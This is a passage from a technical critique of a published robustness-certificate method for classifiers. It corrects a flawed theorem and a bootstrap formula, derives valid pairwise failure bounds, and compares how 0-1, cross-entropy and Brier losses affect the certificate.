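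The mistake is in the step that replaces each distance by δ. This step treats a point near A as close to every point of A, when it need only be close to one. A point in the first cluster is within 1 of A because its own cluster belongs to A, but half of A is 100 away. Replacing 100 with 1 makes the loss change over those pairs look a hundred times smaller than it is. The mistake is visible in the last line of the proof, where the condition no longer mentions A and instead requires two points to be closer than δ.

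In both examples, the loss never changes between two points closer than δ. The theorem fails because its failure set counts differences in loss from points far away, which the radius was supposed to exclude.

### The share of data near A

The other half of the proof has separate errors. McDiarmid's inequality holds only for positive t, so step 2 requires δ > sB. Since P[A] can't exceed 1, s is at least √(½ ln 2), or about 0.59. Even if A were the entire dataset, the radius δ would have to exceed 59% of B, the upper limit on distances. If A contains less than 27% of the data, no radius up to B is large enough. At the small radii that robustness certificates cover, δ − sB is negative.

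Because squaring removes the sign, the formula treats a point far below the mean as if it were far above it. In the two-cluster example, g implies that at least 99% of the data lies within 1 of the sarcastic cluster, when the true figure is 1%. Shrinking the radius towards zero even raises g to 99.5%. Corollary 4.2 has the same problem at every fixed radius, because sB eventually exceeds any such radius as B grows without limit. Its factor 1 − P[A] implies that the rarer A is, the more of the data lies close to it.

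The proof's final formula also drops a factor of 2. Step 2 ends with 2 exp(…), and Corollary B.3 in the appendix, which states the result of step 3, keeps the 2. If the 2 is restored and δ is larger than sB, the lower limit is positive only if δ/B exceeds s + 0.59, which is at least 1.18. No two points are that far apart, so the correctly derived limit is zero or negative for every radius inside the space.

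One can repair this by using the one-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality, which has no factor of 2. The limit on the share near A becomes

1 − exp(−2(δ/B − √(½ ln(1 / P[A])))²),

valid when the difference inside the square is positive. But a much simpler argument beats it. Every point of A is at distance zero from A, so the share near A is at least P[A]. If A holds half the data and δ is 80% of B, the repaired formula guarantees 8.5% and the simple argument guarantees 50%. The simple argument wins for every A and every radius up to B, because P[A] and the exponential term always add up to more than 1. McDiarmid's inequality therefore contributes nothing here, and anyone with a sample can do better still by counting how many points fall near A.

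Correcting only the denominator does not make the theorem true. In the two-cluster example, replacing g with P[A] raises the bound from 0.4% to 40%, but the true share is still 100% under the first reading of the failure set.

No one seems to have corrected the errors. The NeurIPS version contains the same proof. Sun and colleagues submitted their preprint on 3 November 2024, and its public record listed no revision as of April 2025.

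### What holds for pairs

The intended argument works once the reference set is gone. Draw two labelled points independently from the data, and let ΔL be their loss change and d their representation distance. Then

P[ΔL > η and d < δ] ≤ εδ / η.

The proof follows the sketch in the recipe. If a pair has ΔL > η and d < δ, its ratio ΔL/d is larger than η/δ. By Markov's inequality, a ratio with mean ε reaches η/δ with probability at most ε/(η/δ) = εδ/η. If duplicates with different labels make ε infinite, the bound is also infinite, so it holds but gives no information.

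The proof doesn't require a bounded layer, a particular kind of data or a smooth classifier. It also doesn't use the triangle inequality, so cosine distance is allowed. The paper's abstract calls the bounds independent of the data distribution, but this is true only of the formula, since its value depends on the distribution through ε.

The inequality limits near failures to 0.4% of all pairs in the two-cluster example and to 1.2% in the triangle. The true figure is zero in both, so the bound holds but is far from tight.

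The bound εδ/η can be tight. If half the data is at one location with a loss of 0, and the other half is just under δ away with a loss just above η, then half of all pairs fail and εδ/η is also about one half. A better bound would have to use more than the average sensitivity.

The loss change is an absolute difference, so a pair counts as a failure whether the second point has a higher or lower loss. A user who worries only about performance getting worse can halve the bound to εδ/(2η), because the two draws are interchangeable and the loss is equally likely to rise or fall by more than η from the first point to the second. Sun and colleagues mention a similar factor of one half when they compare their measure of vulnerability with TextFooler's success rate, but the symmetry doesn't hold there because an attacker chooses the second point deliberately.

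### Adding the distance floor

In practice, the certificate should use the floored ratio ΔL / max(d, τ) so that its average, ε_τ, stays finite. Replacing distances below τ with τ lowers some ratios, so one has to check that no failing pair's ratio falls below the threshold.

Suppose τ ≤ δ and take a near pair that fails. Its distance d is below δ, and τ is no larger than δ, so max(d, τ) is at most δ. Its loss change is above η. The floored ratio is therefore still larger than η/δ, and Markov's inequality gives

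P[ΔL > η and d < δ] ≤ ε_τ δ / η.

Since ε_τ is never larger than ε, the floor can only improve the bound.

The condition τ ≤ δ matters because the formula can otherwise understate the probability of failure. For example, if every pair is 0.2 apart and the loss changes by 1 in 10% of pairs, a floor of τ = 1 gives a floored sensitivity of 0.1. With a radius of δ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.8, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 6.25%, although 10% of pairs fail. When the radius is smaller than the floor, replacing δ with τ in the formula gives a safe bound, which is 12.5% here.

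### From all pairs to near pairs

The pairwise bound counts failures as a share of all pairs. Turning it into a limit on the share among near pairs requires a division:

P[ΔL > η | d < δ] ≤ εδ / (ηq), where q = P[d < δ].

If 10% of all pairs are near pairs and 2% of all pairs are near pairs that fail, then one near pair in five fails (0.02/0.10). Theorem 4.1 was an attempt to derive the denominator, q, from P[A] and B alone, without using the distances. Estimating q from the same sample of pairs is easier, but q then needs its own lower confidence bound, because an overestimate of q makes the certificate too optimistic.

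Dividing by q can make the conditional bound worse as the radius δ shrinks. If the representations spread smoothly over m dimensions, q is roughly proportional to δᵐ, so the bound is proportional to δ/δᵐ, which grows as δ shrinks when m is above 1. At m = 10, halving the radius halves the numerator but makes near pairs about a thousand times rarer, so the bound rises by a factor of 512. The guarantee is weaker for smaller changes, contrary to what one would expect, because the average over all pairs contains hardly any information about pairs that almost never occur.

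The conditional certificate is therefore most promising at a radius that includes a sizeable share of all pairs. That may happen in a late layer, where a binary classifier can group its inputs into two clusters, one for each predicted class. If the clusters are equal in size and the radius is wide enough to span one of them, q is about one half and dividing by it only doubles the bound. But calling two reviews "near" then means little more than that the classifier labels both favourable or both hostile, and such reviews can differ by much more than a small perturbation.

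Even a good conditional bound averages over the whole population, so it can hide a group for which the classifier is erratic. In another invented dataset, 0.5% of the reviews are at one location and all have a loss of 0. Another 0.5% are at a second location, 0.5 away, and all have a loss of 1. The remaining 99% have a loss of 0 and form a tight cluster 100 away from both.

The sensitivity is about 0.0002, half of it from pairs within the small group and half from pairs that span the gap. With δ = 1 and η = 0.5, the pairwise bound is 0.04%. Near pairs make up 98% of all pairs, so the conditional bound is also 0.04%. Both bounds hold, but a review in the small group has a failing near neighbour half the time. If A is the first of the two small locations, Theorem 4.1 also gives about 0.04% for this group, although half the points near A are in its failure set on either reading.

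So the paper's hope of certifying any subset from one global number cannot be met. What does work is to measure the subset itself. For one fixed point (x, y), Markov's inequality limits the share of the data that is within δ and differs in loss by more than η to

σₖ(x, y) · δ / η,

where σₖ(x, y) is the point's k-volatility. In the example, the k-volatility is 0.01 at the first small location and 0.00005 in the large cluster, a 200-fold difference that the overall average conceals.

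The same idea gives a corrected theorem for a reference set. Let D be the largest distance between two points of A, and let σ_A be the average k-volatility of the points in A. Any point within δ of A is then closer than δ + D to every member of A, which supplies the step that the original proof lacked. If the failure set compares each point with the average member of A, the share of it among points near A is at most

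σ_A (δ + D) / (η · q_A),

where q_A is the share of the data near A and is at least P[A]. For the triangle, this limit is about 1.4, which is consistent with the true share of 100%. It is also above 1 for the small group, where the true share is one half. For rare groups this version will usually certify nothing, because q_A is tiny. It is at least correct, and it shows what a certificate for a subgroup costs: enough data from that subgroup to estimate σ_A, and a group compact enough that D doesn't swamp the radius.

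### One bound for every tolerance and radius

The pairwise statement has one real convenience. The floored sensitivity, ε_τ, doesn't depend on the tolerance or the radius. Suppose that an upper confidence bound, U, is at least ε_τ with 95% confidence. Whenever that single event occurs, the inequality

P[ΔL > η and d < δ] ≤ Uδ / η

holds for every tolerance above zero and every radius from τ up, all at once. With U = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, for example, the failure bounds are:

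| Radius δ | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 2% |

All nine statements hold together with 95% confidence. With nine separate estimates, each with a 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one false statement could have been up to 45%, and keeping it at 5% would have required a stricter confidence level for each. Users can also choose the radius and tolerance after seeing the data without invalidating the confidence statement, as such a choice normally would. They still have to fix the layer, the distance, the loss function and the floor beforehand, because each of these changes ε_τ.

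The conditional version has only part of this convenience because q changes with the radius. But q never decreases as the radius grows, so a lower bound on q at δ = τ also holds at every larger radius, though it is pessimistic there.

### The cost of far pairs

Generality has a price, and much of it comes from pairs that can't possibly be failures. Set the floor equal to the radius. Multiplying the floored sensitivity by δ then splits it into two parts:

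ε_δ · δ = E[ΔL · 1{d < δ}] + E[ΔL · (δ/d) · 1{d ≥ δ}].

The first term is the loss change among near pairs. The second term comes from far pairs, which the certificate doesn't cover, and it inflates the bound.

The four reviews from the earlier table show how near and far pairs contribute to the bound. If their six pairs are the whole population and the radius and floor are both 2.5, three pairs are near (A–B, B–C and C–D). The loss changes by 1 in the first two, so a third of all pairs are near failures. With the 0-1 loss, every tolerance below 1 gives the same failures, so we can set η = 1 in the formula. The near pairs then contribute 2/6, or 0.333, which equals the true share. The only excess comes from the far pair B–D, which has a loss change of 1 at distance 4 and adds (2.5/4)/6, or 0.104, bringing the bound to 43.8%. Without any floor, the bound would have been 73%.

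With a finer loss such as cross-entropy, near pairs also add slack. A loss change below η counts towards the average even though the pair doesn't fail, and a change of 5η counts as much as five failures with changes of about η each.

Far pairs contribute most of the sensitivity when a classifier's errors are concentrated in a separate region. In the two-cluster example, they contribute all of it because both inputs in every near pair have the same loss. More of the bound is likely to come from comparisons between difficult and easy inputs when a layer separates the two groups better.

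There is an inexpensive remedy. Before looking at the certification sample, choose the largest radius of interest, R, and set the ratio to zero for every pair at distance R or more:

Z = (ΔL / max(d, τ)) · 1{d < R}.

For any radius δ between τ and R, a near pair that fails has a distance below R, so its ratio is unchanged and still exceeds η/δ. The proof therefore still holds with the average of Z in place of ε_τ, and one confidence bound still covers every tolerance and every radius in that range. In the two-cluster example, setting R = 1 makes the average of Z zero, and the failure bound falls from 0.4% to the true value, zero. For the four reviews, R = 2.5 removes the pair B–D and lowers the bound to exactly 33.3%.

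## How the loss function changes what is certified

The inequality P[ΔL > η and d < δ] ≤ εδ / η holds for any loss function, but the loss function determines what counts as a failure. A prediction can change without changing the loss, and vice versa. The loss function also affects the size of the bound, sometimes by a lot.

### Right and wrong answers

Under the 0-1 loss, a near pair fails when the classifier gets one point right and the other wrong. A pair with two wrong answers counts as robust, even if the answers differ. If a digit classifier reads one handwritten 3 as an 8 and a nearly identical 3 as a 5, the loss doesn't change. A classifier that is always wrong has zero sensitivity and a perfect certificate, so a certificate means little without the classifier's accuracy.

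The 0-1 loss also ignores confidence. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it depends only on which side of a threshold the predicted probability lies. With two classes, the loss stays at 0 when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, but rises to 1 when that probability falls further to 0.49.

Since a pair's loss change is either 0 or 1, there is no tolerance to choose, but Sun and colleagues use the 0-1 loss in their certification algorithm and plot a separate curve for each of several tolerances. They define the failure set by comparing a point's loss with the average over a reference set, so the difference can be a fraction, but it takes only two values. If the classifier's error rate on the reference set is e, the difference is 1 − e for a misclassified point and e for a correctly classified one. At 94% accuracy these values are 0.94 and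 0.06, so for every tolerance between them the failure set consists of the misclassified points.

The algorithm uses the whole sample as its reference set. For any tolerance in that range, the probability it is meant to bound is therefore the error rate among new points near a sampled one. Anyone with labelled test data can estimate that rate by counting mistakes, without measuring sensitivity. The pairwise version avoids this problem because it compares two points directly.

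### Each point keeps its own label

The loss change scores each point against its own label, so it allows a perturbation to change the answer when the answer ought to change. For "I am happy" and "I am sad", which share a label only in the sentence-structure task, the 0-1 loss behaves as follows:

| Task | Classifier's answers | Prediction changes? | 0-1 loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | both right | yes | 0 |
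| Sentiment | "favourable" for both | no | 1 |
| Sentiment | both wrong | yes | 0 |
| Structure | both right | no | 0 |
| Structure | one right, one wrong | yes | 1 |

With two classes, the 0-1 loss changes between two points with the same label exactly when the prediction changes. If their labels differ, the loss changes exactly when the prediction stays the same.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of robustness that differ in the same way. The "constant in the ball" definition compares the classifier's answer at a perturbed input with the original input's label. The "exact in the ball" definition uses the correct label for the perturbed input instead. Under the first definition, even a classifier that is right everywhere can have a robust risk of 100%. The paper's example is a parity function, which reports whether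 a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer.

The second definition never penalises a perfect classifier, but it requires the correct label of every perturbed input. The first requires only the labels of the test points, as *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) notes. Sun and colleagues meet the second definition's requirement by taking both points of a pair from labelled data, so their measure can't score unlabelled sentences, which include almost everything an attack program writes. Attack tests therefore usually use the original label instead. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of TextFooler's word swaps had changed the true sentiment of a review, in which case the test counted a correct answer as a successful attack.

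To consider only perturbations that preserve the label, one can set the ratio to zero for every pair with different labels, as for far pairs. With two classes and the 0-1 loss, this directly limits how often the prediction changes between near points with the same label.

### Cross-entropy and the log 2 threshold

Cross-entropy takes confidence into account. A loss change of η means that the probabilities the classifier assigns to the correct classes at the two points differ by a factor of e^η, which is about 1.65 for η = 0.5. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 just exceeds this tolerance, and so does a fall from 0.01 to 0.006, even though the classifier was already badly wrong in the second case.

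A small change in cross-entropy can also guarantee a correct classification. Suppose (x, y) has loss L and its neighbour (x′, y′) is within the tolerance, so that its loss L′ is at most L + η. If p′ is the probability that the classifier gives to the neighbour's correct class, then

p′ = exp(−L′) ≥ exp(−(L + η)).

If L + η is below log 2, or about 0.693, then p′ is above ½, so no other class can have a higher probability and the classifier labels the neighbour correctly. For example, with L = 0.1 and η = 0.5, p′ is at least exp(−0.6), or about 0.549. The correct class here is the neighbour's own, which may differ from y.

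This turns the certificate into a statement about mistakes. Call the first point of a pair safe if its loss is below log 2 − η, which means that its correct class has a probability above e^η / 2. If the first point is safe and the second is misclassified, the loss has changed by more than η. The reverse case is equally likely and also a failure, and the two can't happen together. The probability of drawing a near pair with a safe first point and a misclassified second point is therefore at most

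εδ / (2η).

Choosing the tolerance is then a trade-off, shown here for εδ = 0.01:

| Tolerance η | Probability needed for a safe point | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.553 | 5% |
| 0.25 | above 0.642 | 2% |
| 0.5 | above 0.824 | 1% |
| 0.6 | above 0.911 | 0.83% |

A larger tolerance gives a smaller bound, but the bound covers fewer starting points, and when the tolerance is above log 2 it gives no information about correctness. A user can report the whole table from a single confidence bound.

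With more than two classes, a loss below the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a correct prediction. With ten classes, the true class can have the highest probability at 0.2, where the loss is 1.61. A mistake is certain only when the loss is above log 10, or 2.30.

Cross-entropy's main drawback is that it has no upper limit. If the classifier gives a point's correct class a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. Pairing that point with one whose loss is 0.1 adds as much to the average as 27 pairs that only just fail at η = 0.5. A mislabelled review can have this effect even when the classifier is right about it. The distance floor doesn't help, since it limits only the denominator of the ratio.

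### Bounded losses

Researchers who work on PAC-Bayes certificates, which bound the average loss of a network with randomly drawn weights, face the same problem because their bounds need a loss between 0 and 1. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) replaces any probability below a small value, p_min, with p_min itself. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) does this with p_min = 0.0001 and also rescales the result:

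clipped loss = log(max(p, p_min)) / log(p_min).

Both works use the clipped loss to find good weights and then certify the 0-1 loss. One reason not to train on the 0-1 loss as well is that its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so ordinary gradient-based training can't minimise it. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, had to develop a special method for optimising bounds on the 0-1 loss.

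Clipping cannot increase the difference between two losses, so before any rescaling it never raises the sensitivity. However, it gives all probabilities below p_min the same loss. With p_min = 0.0001, the loss can still reach 9.2 before rescaling, about 13 times log 2, so a confident mistake still has a large effect. If the aim is to certify correct classification, p_min can be raised to ½. Every misclassified point then has a loss of exactly log 2, and the argument about safe points still holds.

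The Brier score is bounded without clipping. For two classes it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class, so it runs from 0 to 1. A point with a score below ¼ is correctly classified, so the condition L + η < ¼ replaces the log 2 condition. But the score is almost flat near p = 1. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.90 changes it by only 0.01, compared with 0.095 for cross-entropy, so it is a poor choice for detecting an early loss of confidence.

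With three or more classes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all classes. As *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) observes, it then depends on the whole list of probabilities. For example, if there are three classes and the correct one has probability 0.6, the score is 0.32 when the other two have 0.4 and 0, but 0.24 when they have 0.2 each.

### When the loss improves

Improvements count as failures because the loss change is absolute. A one-sided version replaces ΔL with

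ΔL⁺ = max(L(x′, y′) − L(x, y), 0),

where L(x, y) is the loss at the first point and L(x′, y′) is the loss at the second. The average of ΔL⁺ / d over random pairs is exactly ε/2, which gives the halved bound from before, so measuring it separately offers no further improvement.

This symmetry doesn't hold for a fixed starting point. In the example with four reviews, B was the only mistake and had the highest k-volatility, 0.58. Its loss can't get worse, so its one-sided k-volatility is zero. The values for A, C and D stay at 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, because all of their volatility came from the comparison with B. The average of the four is 0.146, half the original sensitivity, but B has gone from the least stable review to the most stable. The absolute version is better for finding where the classifier is erratic, and the one-sided version is better for assessing what a user could lose.

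Attack tests usually start from inputs that the classifier gets right. With the 0-1 loss, the corresponding figure is the probability that a second random point is both near the first and misclassified, given that the first is classified correctly. This probability is at most εδ / (2a), where a is the classifier's accuracy.

### The same pairs under three losses

Suppose that 100 disjoint pairs from a two-class test set are all closer than the radius. To keep distance out of the comparison, set the radius and the floor to 1, so that each ratio equals the loss change. The aim is to limit the share of pairs in which one point has a probability of at least 0.9 for its correct class and the other is misclassified. That requires a tolerance of 1 for the 0-1 loss, log 2 + log 0.9 = 0.588 for cross-entropy, and 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 for the Brier score. (A change exactly equal to the tolerance counts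 as a failure here, which Markov's inequality allows.)

| Pairs | Probabilities of the correct classes | 0-1 change | Cross-entropy change | Brier change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.0075 |
| 6 | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.1575 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 0.40 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.3575 |
| 1 | 0.95 and 0.001 | 1 | 6.856 | 0.9955 |
| Average | | 0.04 | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| Failure bound | | 4% | 29% | 15% |

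These bounds treat the sample average as the true sensitivity, so a real certificate would be somewhat looser. The same four pairs fail under all three losses, but only the 0-1 bound equals the true share of 4%. The single confident mistake contributes 40% of the cross-entropy total. If its probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the cross-entropy bound would rise to 41%, but the 0-1 bound would stay at 4%. Clipping the cross-entropy at ½ lowers its bound from 29% to 17%.

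The 0-1 loss gives a loose bound when many points are close to the decision threshold. If all 100 pairs had probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the true share would be zero, because no pair would contain a point at 0.9 or above. The bound would be 100% with the 0-1 loss, 14% with cross-entropy and 17% with the Brier score.

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't affect the bound, because the sensitivity ε and the tolerance η are multiplied by the same constant. For example, measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural units changes the threshold from log 2 to 1 but leaves every failure bound the same. A nonlinear rescaling can change the bound, even if it preserves the order of the losses. With two classes, a cross-entropy of L corresponds to a Brier score of (1 − e^(−L))², so both losses rank points in the same order, yet one gives a failure bound of 29% and the other 15%.

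This suggests designing a loss for the statement one wants to certify. For example, the loss could be 0 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9 or more, 1 when it has ½ or less, and linear in between. With a tolerance of 1, the bound is 8.5% for the pairs in the table and 5% for the pairs near the threshold. Both bounds are better than those from cross-entropy and the Brier score, and this loss avoids the 0-1 loss's collapse near the threshold. As with any loss, the user has to fix its shape before looking at the certification sample.

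### What the paper requires of a loss

Sun and colleagues assume that the loss is zero only when the output equals the label. The straight-line loss violates this assumption because it is zero for any probability from 0.9 up. The hinge loss, which *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) lists among the common substitutes for the 0-1 loss, also violates it because it is zero whenever the correct class's score leads by at least a fixed margin. The pairwise certificate doesn't need this assumption, because its proof uses only that ΔL is never negative.

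Two of the paper's other results also require the loss to be Lipschitz in both the output and the label. The common losses compare as follows for two classes, taking the output to be a probability except where noted:

| Loss | Zero only for a perfect output | Lipschitz in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | yes, if the output is a class | no, it jumps at ½ |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no, its slope is 1/p |
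| Clipped cross-entropy, p_min = 0.0001 | yes | yes, with a constant of about 1,086 |
| Brier | yes | yes, with a constant of 2 |

The clipped loss qualifies, but with a constant so large that the resulting bounds would be of little use. (If the output is a class and any two classes are at distance 1, the 0-1 loss is Lipschitz too, but then the classifier itself is Lipschitz only if a gap separates the inputs it assigns to different classes.)

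A converse result concludes that a knowledge-continuous classifier is Lipschitz on average, so that its output is stable as well as its loss. It requires the distance between any two outputs to be at most a constant times the difference in their losses against the same label, for every label. Sun and colleagues write that computer vision generally meets their assumptions, but with three or more classes the usual losses fail this one. Under cross-entropy, the different outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) have the same loss if the first class is correct. The 0-1 loss also gives two different wrong answers the same loss. With two classes, cross-entropy meets the condition, but the Brier score doesn't, because it is too flat near p = 1. For a problem such as recognising ten digits, a stable loss therefore doesn't imply a stable output, so anyone who needs stable predictions has to measure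 changes in the output itself and compare them with the margin between the top two classes.

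## The bootstrap upper bound and the certification algorithm

The certificate needs an upper confidence bound, U, on the sensitivity. Sun and colleagues compute U by the bootstrap, in an algorithm near the end of their paper. Two errors in the printed formula make the bound too low. Correcting them gives a standard bootstrap bound, which is approximately valid for large samples but can fail when large ratios are rare. Other bounds hold at every sample size if the ratio has a known maximum.

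### The published algorithm

The user supplies a classifier, n labelled data points, a hidden layer, a radius δ, a tolerance η, an error level α and a number of resamples, k. (In the rest of the paper, k is the layer.) The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the loss function to the 0-1 loss.
2. Draw n points from the sample with replacement, so that some points appear more than once and others not at all.
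3. Run EstKVol, the estimator of sensitivity, on the n drawn points and store the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k results, U₁ to U_k.
5. Compute ε_U = mean(U) + Φ⁻¹(α) · std(U) / √k, where std is the standard deviation and Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α.
6. Set B to the largest representation distance between any two points in the sample.
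7. Compute V = η · (1 − exp(−2(δ/B − s)²)), where s = √(½ ln 2n).
8. Return 1 − ε_U δ / V, or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range.

The proof of correctness takes three sentences. Bootstrap a 1 − α confidence interval to bound the volatility from above, apply Theorem 4.1 with the 0-1 loss, and the result follows. The result is a corollary which states that, with probability 1 − α, the output bounds the probability that a point near the sample is in the failure set. (The output is one minus the failure bound, so the corollary must mean the probability that the point is *not* in the failure set.)

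This relies on Theorem 4.1, which is false. The proof also treats the bootstrap interval as if it had exactly its stated confidence level at any sample size. Step 6 uses the largest distance in the sample, but the theorem needs a number above every distance in the layer. The formula for s comes from setting P[A], the probability of the reference set, to 1/n. But the reference set is the whole sample, so P[A] is 1 when measured on the sample, and 0 in the population if no input ever repeats.

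V has little effect on the result because it is never larger than η and, with 15,000 points, is at least 96% of η at every radius up to B. The algorithm therefore returns almost exactly 1 − ε_U δ/η, which is one minus the pairwise failure bound. So if ε_U is at least the true sensitivity, the output is a valid lower limit on the probability that a random pair is *not* a near pair that fails. It doesn't limit the failure rate among near pairs. A user can get the same guarantee more simply by replacing V with η and skipping steps 6 and 7.

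That leaves ε_U, assuming that EstKVol returns an average instead of the printed sum.

### Two slips in one formula

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example of step 5 uses 20 independent pairs instead of all pairs from one sample. Two pairs have a ratio of 1 and the other eighteen have a ratio of 0, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.1. The averages of the resamples have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or about 0.067.

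For α = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645. With 1,000 resamples, step 5 gives

0.1 − 1.645 × 0.067 / √1,000 = 0.0965.

This "upper bound" is lower than the estimate. The formula needs Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is +1.645.

The second mistake is dividing by √k. The standard deviation of the resampled averages already approximates the sampling error of the estimate. Dividing it by √k instead gives the error from using k resamples rather than infinitely many, which more resampling can make arbitrarily small without any new data. With the sign corrected, the bound is 0.1035 for 1,000 resamples and 0.10035 for 100,000, though both use the same 20 pairs. A bound that close to the estimate falls below the true sensitivity in roughly half of all samples, when it should do so in 5%.

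With both slips corrected, the bound is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.067, or 0.21. This is the "standard interval", an estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. In *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, DiCiccio and Efron (1996) call it by far the favourite approximation. The slips may appear only in the printed version, but anyone who implements the algorithm from the paper will reproduce them.

Sun and colleagues based their algorithm on the one by Cohen and colleagues, which has an exact confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues count votes, so they need to bound a single proportion, one of the few problems with an exact solution. DiCiccio and Efron describe the exact intervals as a small catalogue for special situations. Sun and colleagues estimate an average of ratios, which isn't in that catalogue, so the bootstrap looks attractive.

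### The percentile bootstrap

The simplest bootstrap bound needs no normal approximation. Compute the average of each resample, sort the averages, and take the 95th percentile as U.

In the example, a resample's average depends only on how many of its 20 draws land on one of the two failing pairs. Each draw does so with probability 0.1, so the exact distribution is easy to calculate:

| Resampled average | Probability |
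|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% |
| 0.05 | 27.0% |
| 0.10 | 28.5% |
| 0.15 | 19.0% |
| 0.20 | 9.0% |
| 0.25 or more | 4.3% |

The first four rows add up to 86.7% and the first five to 95.7%, so the 95th percentile is 0.20. The exact method for proportions gives 0.283 for the same data.

A sample with too few failing pairs can make the percentile bound too low. Its average is low, and its ratios also vary less, so its resamples stay close together and the bound is only slightly above an estimate that is already too low. If the true average is 0.1, a sample of 20 pairs contains no failing pair 12.2% of the time, which makes the bound 0. In every other sample the bound is at least 0.15, so the actual confidence level is 87.8% instead of 95%.

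### Correcting for skew

Two refinements address this problem. The bootstrap-t, or percentile-t, measures each resample's error in units of that resample's own standard error:

t* = (ε̂* − ε̂) / (S* / √m).

Here m is the number of independent pairs, ε̂ is the original estimate, and ε̂* and S* are the average and standard deviation of the resampled ratios. If t₀.₀₅ is the 5th percentile of these values and S is the standard deviation of the original ratios, the upper bound is

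U = ε̂ − t₀.₀₅ · S / √m.

Resamples with few failures have a small S*, so their t* is strongly negative. They usually push t₀.₀₅ well below −1.645, which correctly raises the bound.

In the 20-pair example, the correction is so large that the upper bound is infinite. The 12.2% of resamples with no failing pair have S* = 0, so their t* is minus infinity, and they make up more than 5% of all resamples. A 95% bound of this kind is finite only if the sample contains at least three failing pairs.

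The other refinement is BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It reads U from the sorted averages as before, but at an adjusted percentile:

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.645) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.645)) ).

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. The bias correction, z₀, is zero when half the resampled averages are below the original estimate. The acceleration, a, reflects how quickly the standard error grows with the true average. For an average, it equals the skewness of the data divided by 6√m. When both are zero, the formula returns the 95th percentile. In the example, a is 0.10 and z₀ is 0.09 (counting half of the tied averages as below the estimate), so the bound is the 98.5th percentile, 0.25. This is closer to the exact value of 0.283 but still too low.

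Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared seven bootstrap methods and found these two the most promising. Some of the others had serious errors in coverage, which is the share of samples whose bound is true. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, showed that the bootstrap-t reduces the coverage error from order 1/√n to order 1/n, where n is the sample size. A sample 100 times larger then cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

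These rates are asymptotic, so they don't bound the error at 100 pairs or at 10,000. The 1986 result is also for continuous distributions, whereas most ratios under the 0-1 loss are exactly zero.

In the same paper, Hall found that the gain in accuracy holds for any number B of resamples, so long as the confidence level is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). For 95%, B can be 19 or 999. Too few resamples can make the interval longer, but the gain remains even if B stays fixed as the data grow. So extra resamples don't make up for missing data, although the division by √k in the published formula would imply that they do.

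### Resample points, not pairs

The examples so far use independent pairs, but EstKVol uses every pair in the sample, so one badly classified point affects many ratios. Resampling the pairs would treat those ratios as independent and greatly understate the error.

Suppose a classifier is wrong 1% of the time and, for simplicity, that all 1,000 points in the sample are at distance 1 from one another. The ratio is 1 when exactly one point of a pair is misclassified, so the true sensitivity is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198. The estimate's actual standard error is about 0.0062, but treating the 499,500 pairs as independent gives 0.0002, which is about 31 times too small. A "95%" upper bound based on the smaller figure holds only if the sample contains at least ten mistakes, which it does about 54% of the time.

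Sun and colleagues avoid this error because step 2 resamples points and step 3 then forms the pairs. An average over all pairs is a U-statistic, and a V-statistic also pairs each point with itself. Arcones and Gine (1992), in *On the Bootstrap of U and V Statistics*, prove that the bootstrap works for both in large samples if the tails are not too heavy. A ratio with a known maximum always meets this condition.

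*On the Edgeworth Expansion and the Bootstrap Approximation for a Studentized U-Statistic* (Helmers, 1991) gives a sharper result for a U-statistic divided by its estimated standard error, as in the bootstrap-t. The bootstrap approximates the distribution of this statistic better than the normal curve does. One condition is that a point's k-volatility, which is the average of the ratio when that point is fixed and the other is random, does not take values only on an evenly spaced grid. This normally holds in a layer where distances vary continuously.

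Resampling points, however, can pair a point with its own copy. Any two draws pick the same original point with probability 1/n, so a resample of 1,000 points contains about 500 such pairs. Their ratio is 0/0, like that of the self-pairs in EstKVol, so they should likewise be left out of both the sum and the count.

### A sample without failures

No bootstrap method can recover information that the sample lacks. Suppose the ratio is 1 for 1% of pairs and 0 for the rest, and the sample is 100 independent pairs. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The percentile bound is then 0, as in the earlier case of 500 zeros, BCa has nothing to adjust, and the bootstrap-t divides zero by zero. If the sample contains at least one failing pair, the percentile bound is at least 0.03, which is above the true value of 0.01, so the nominal 95% bound holds in 63.4% of samples.

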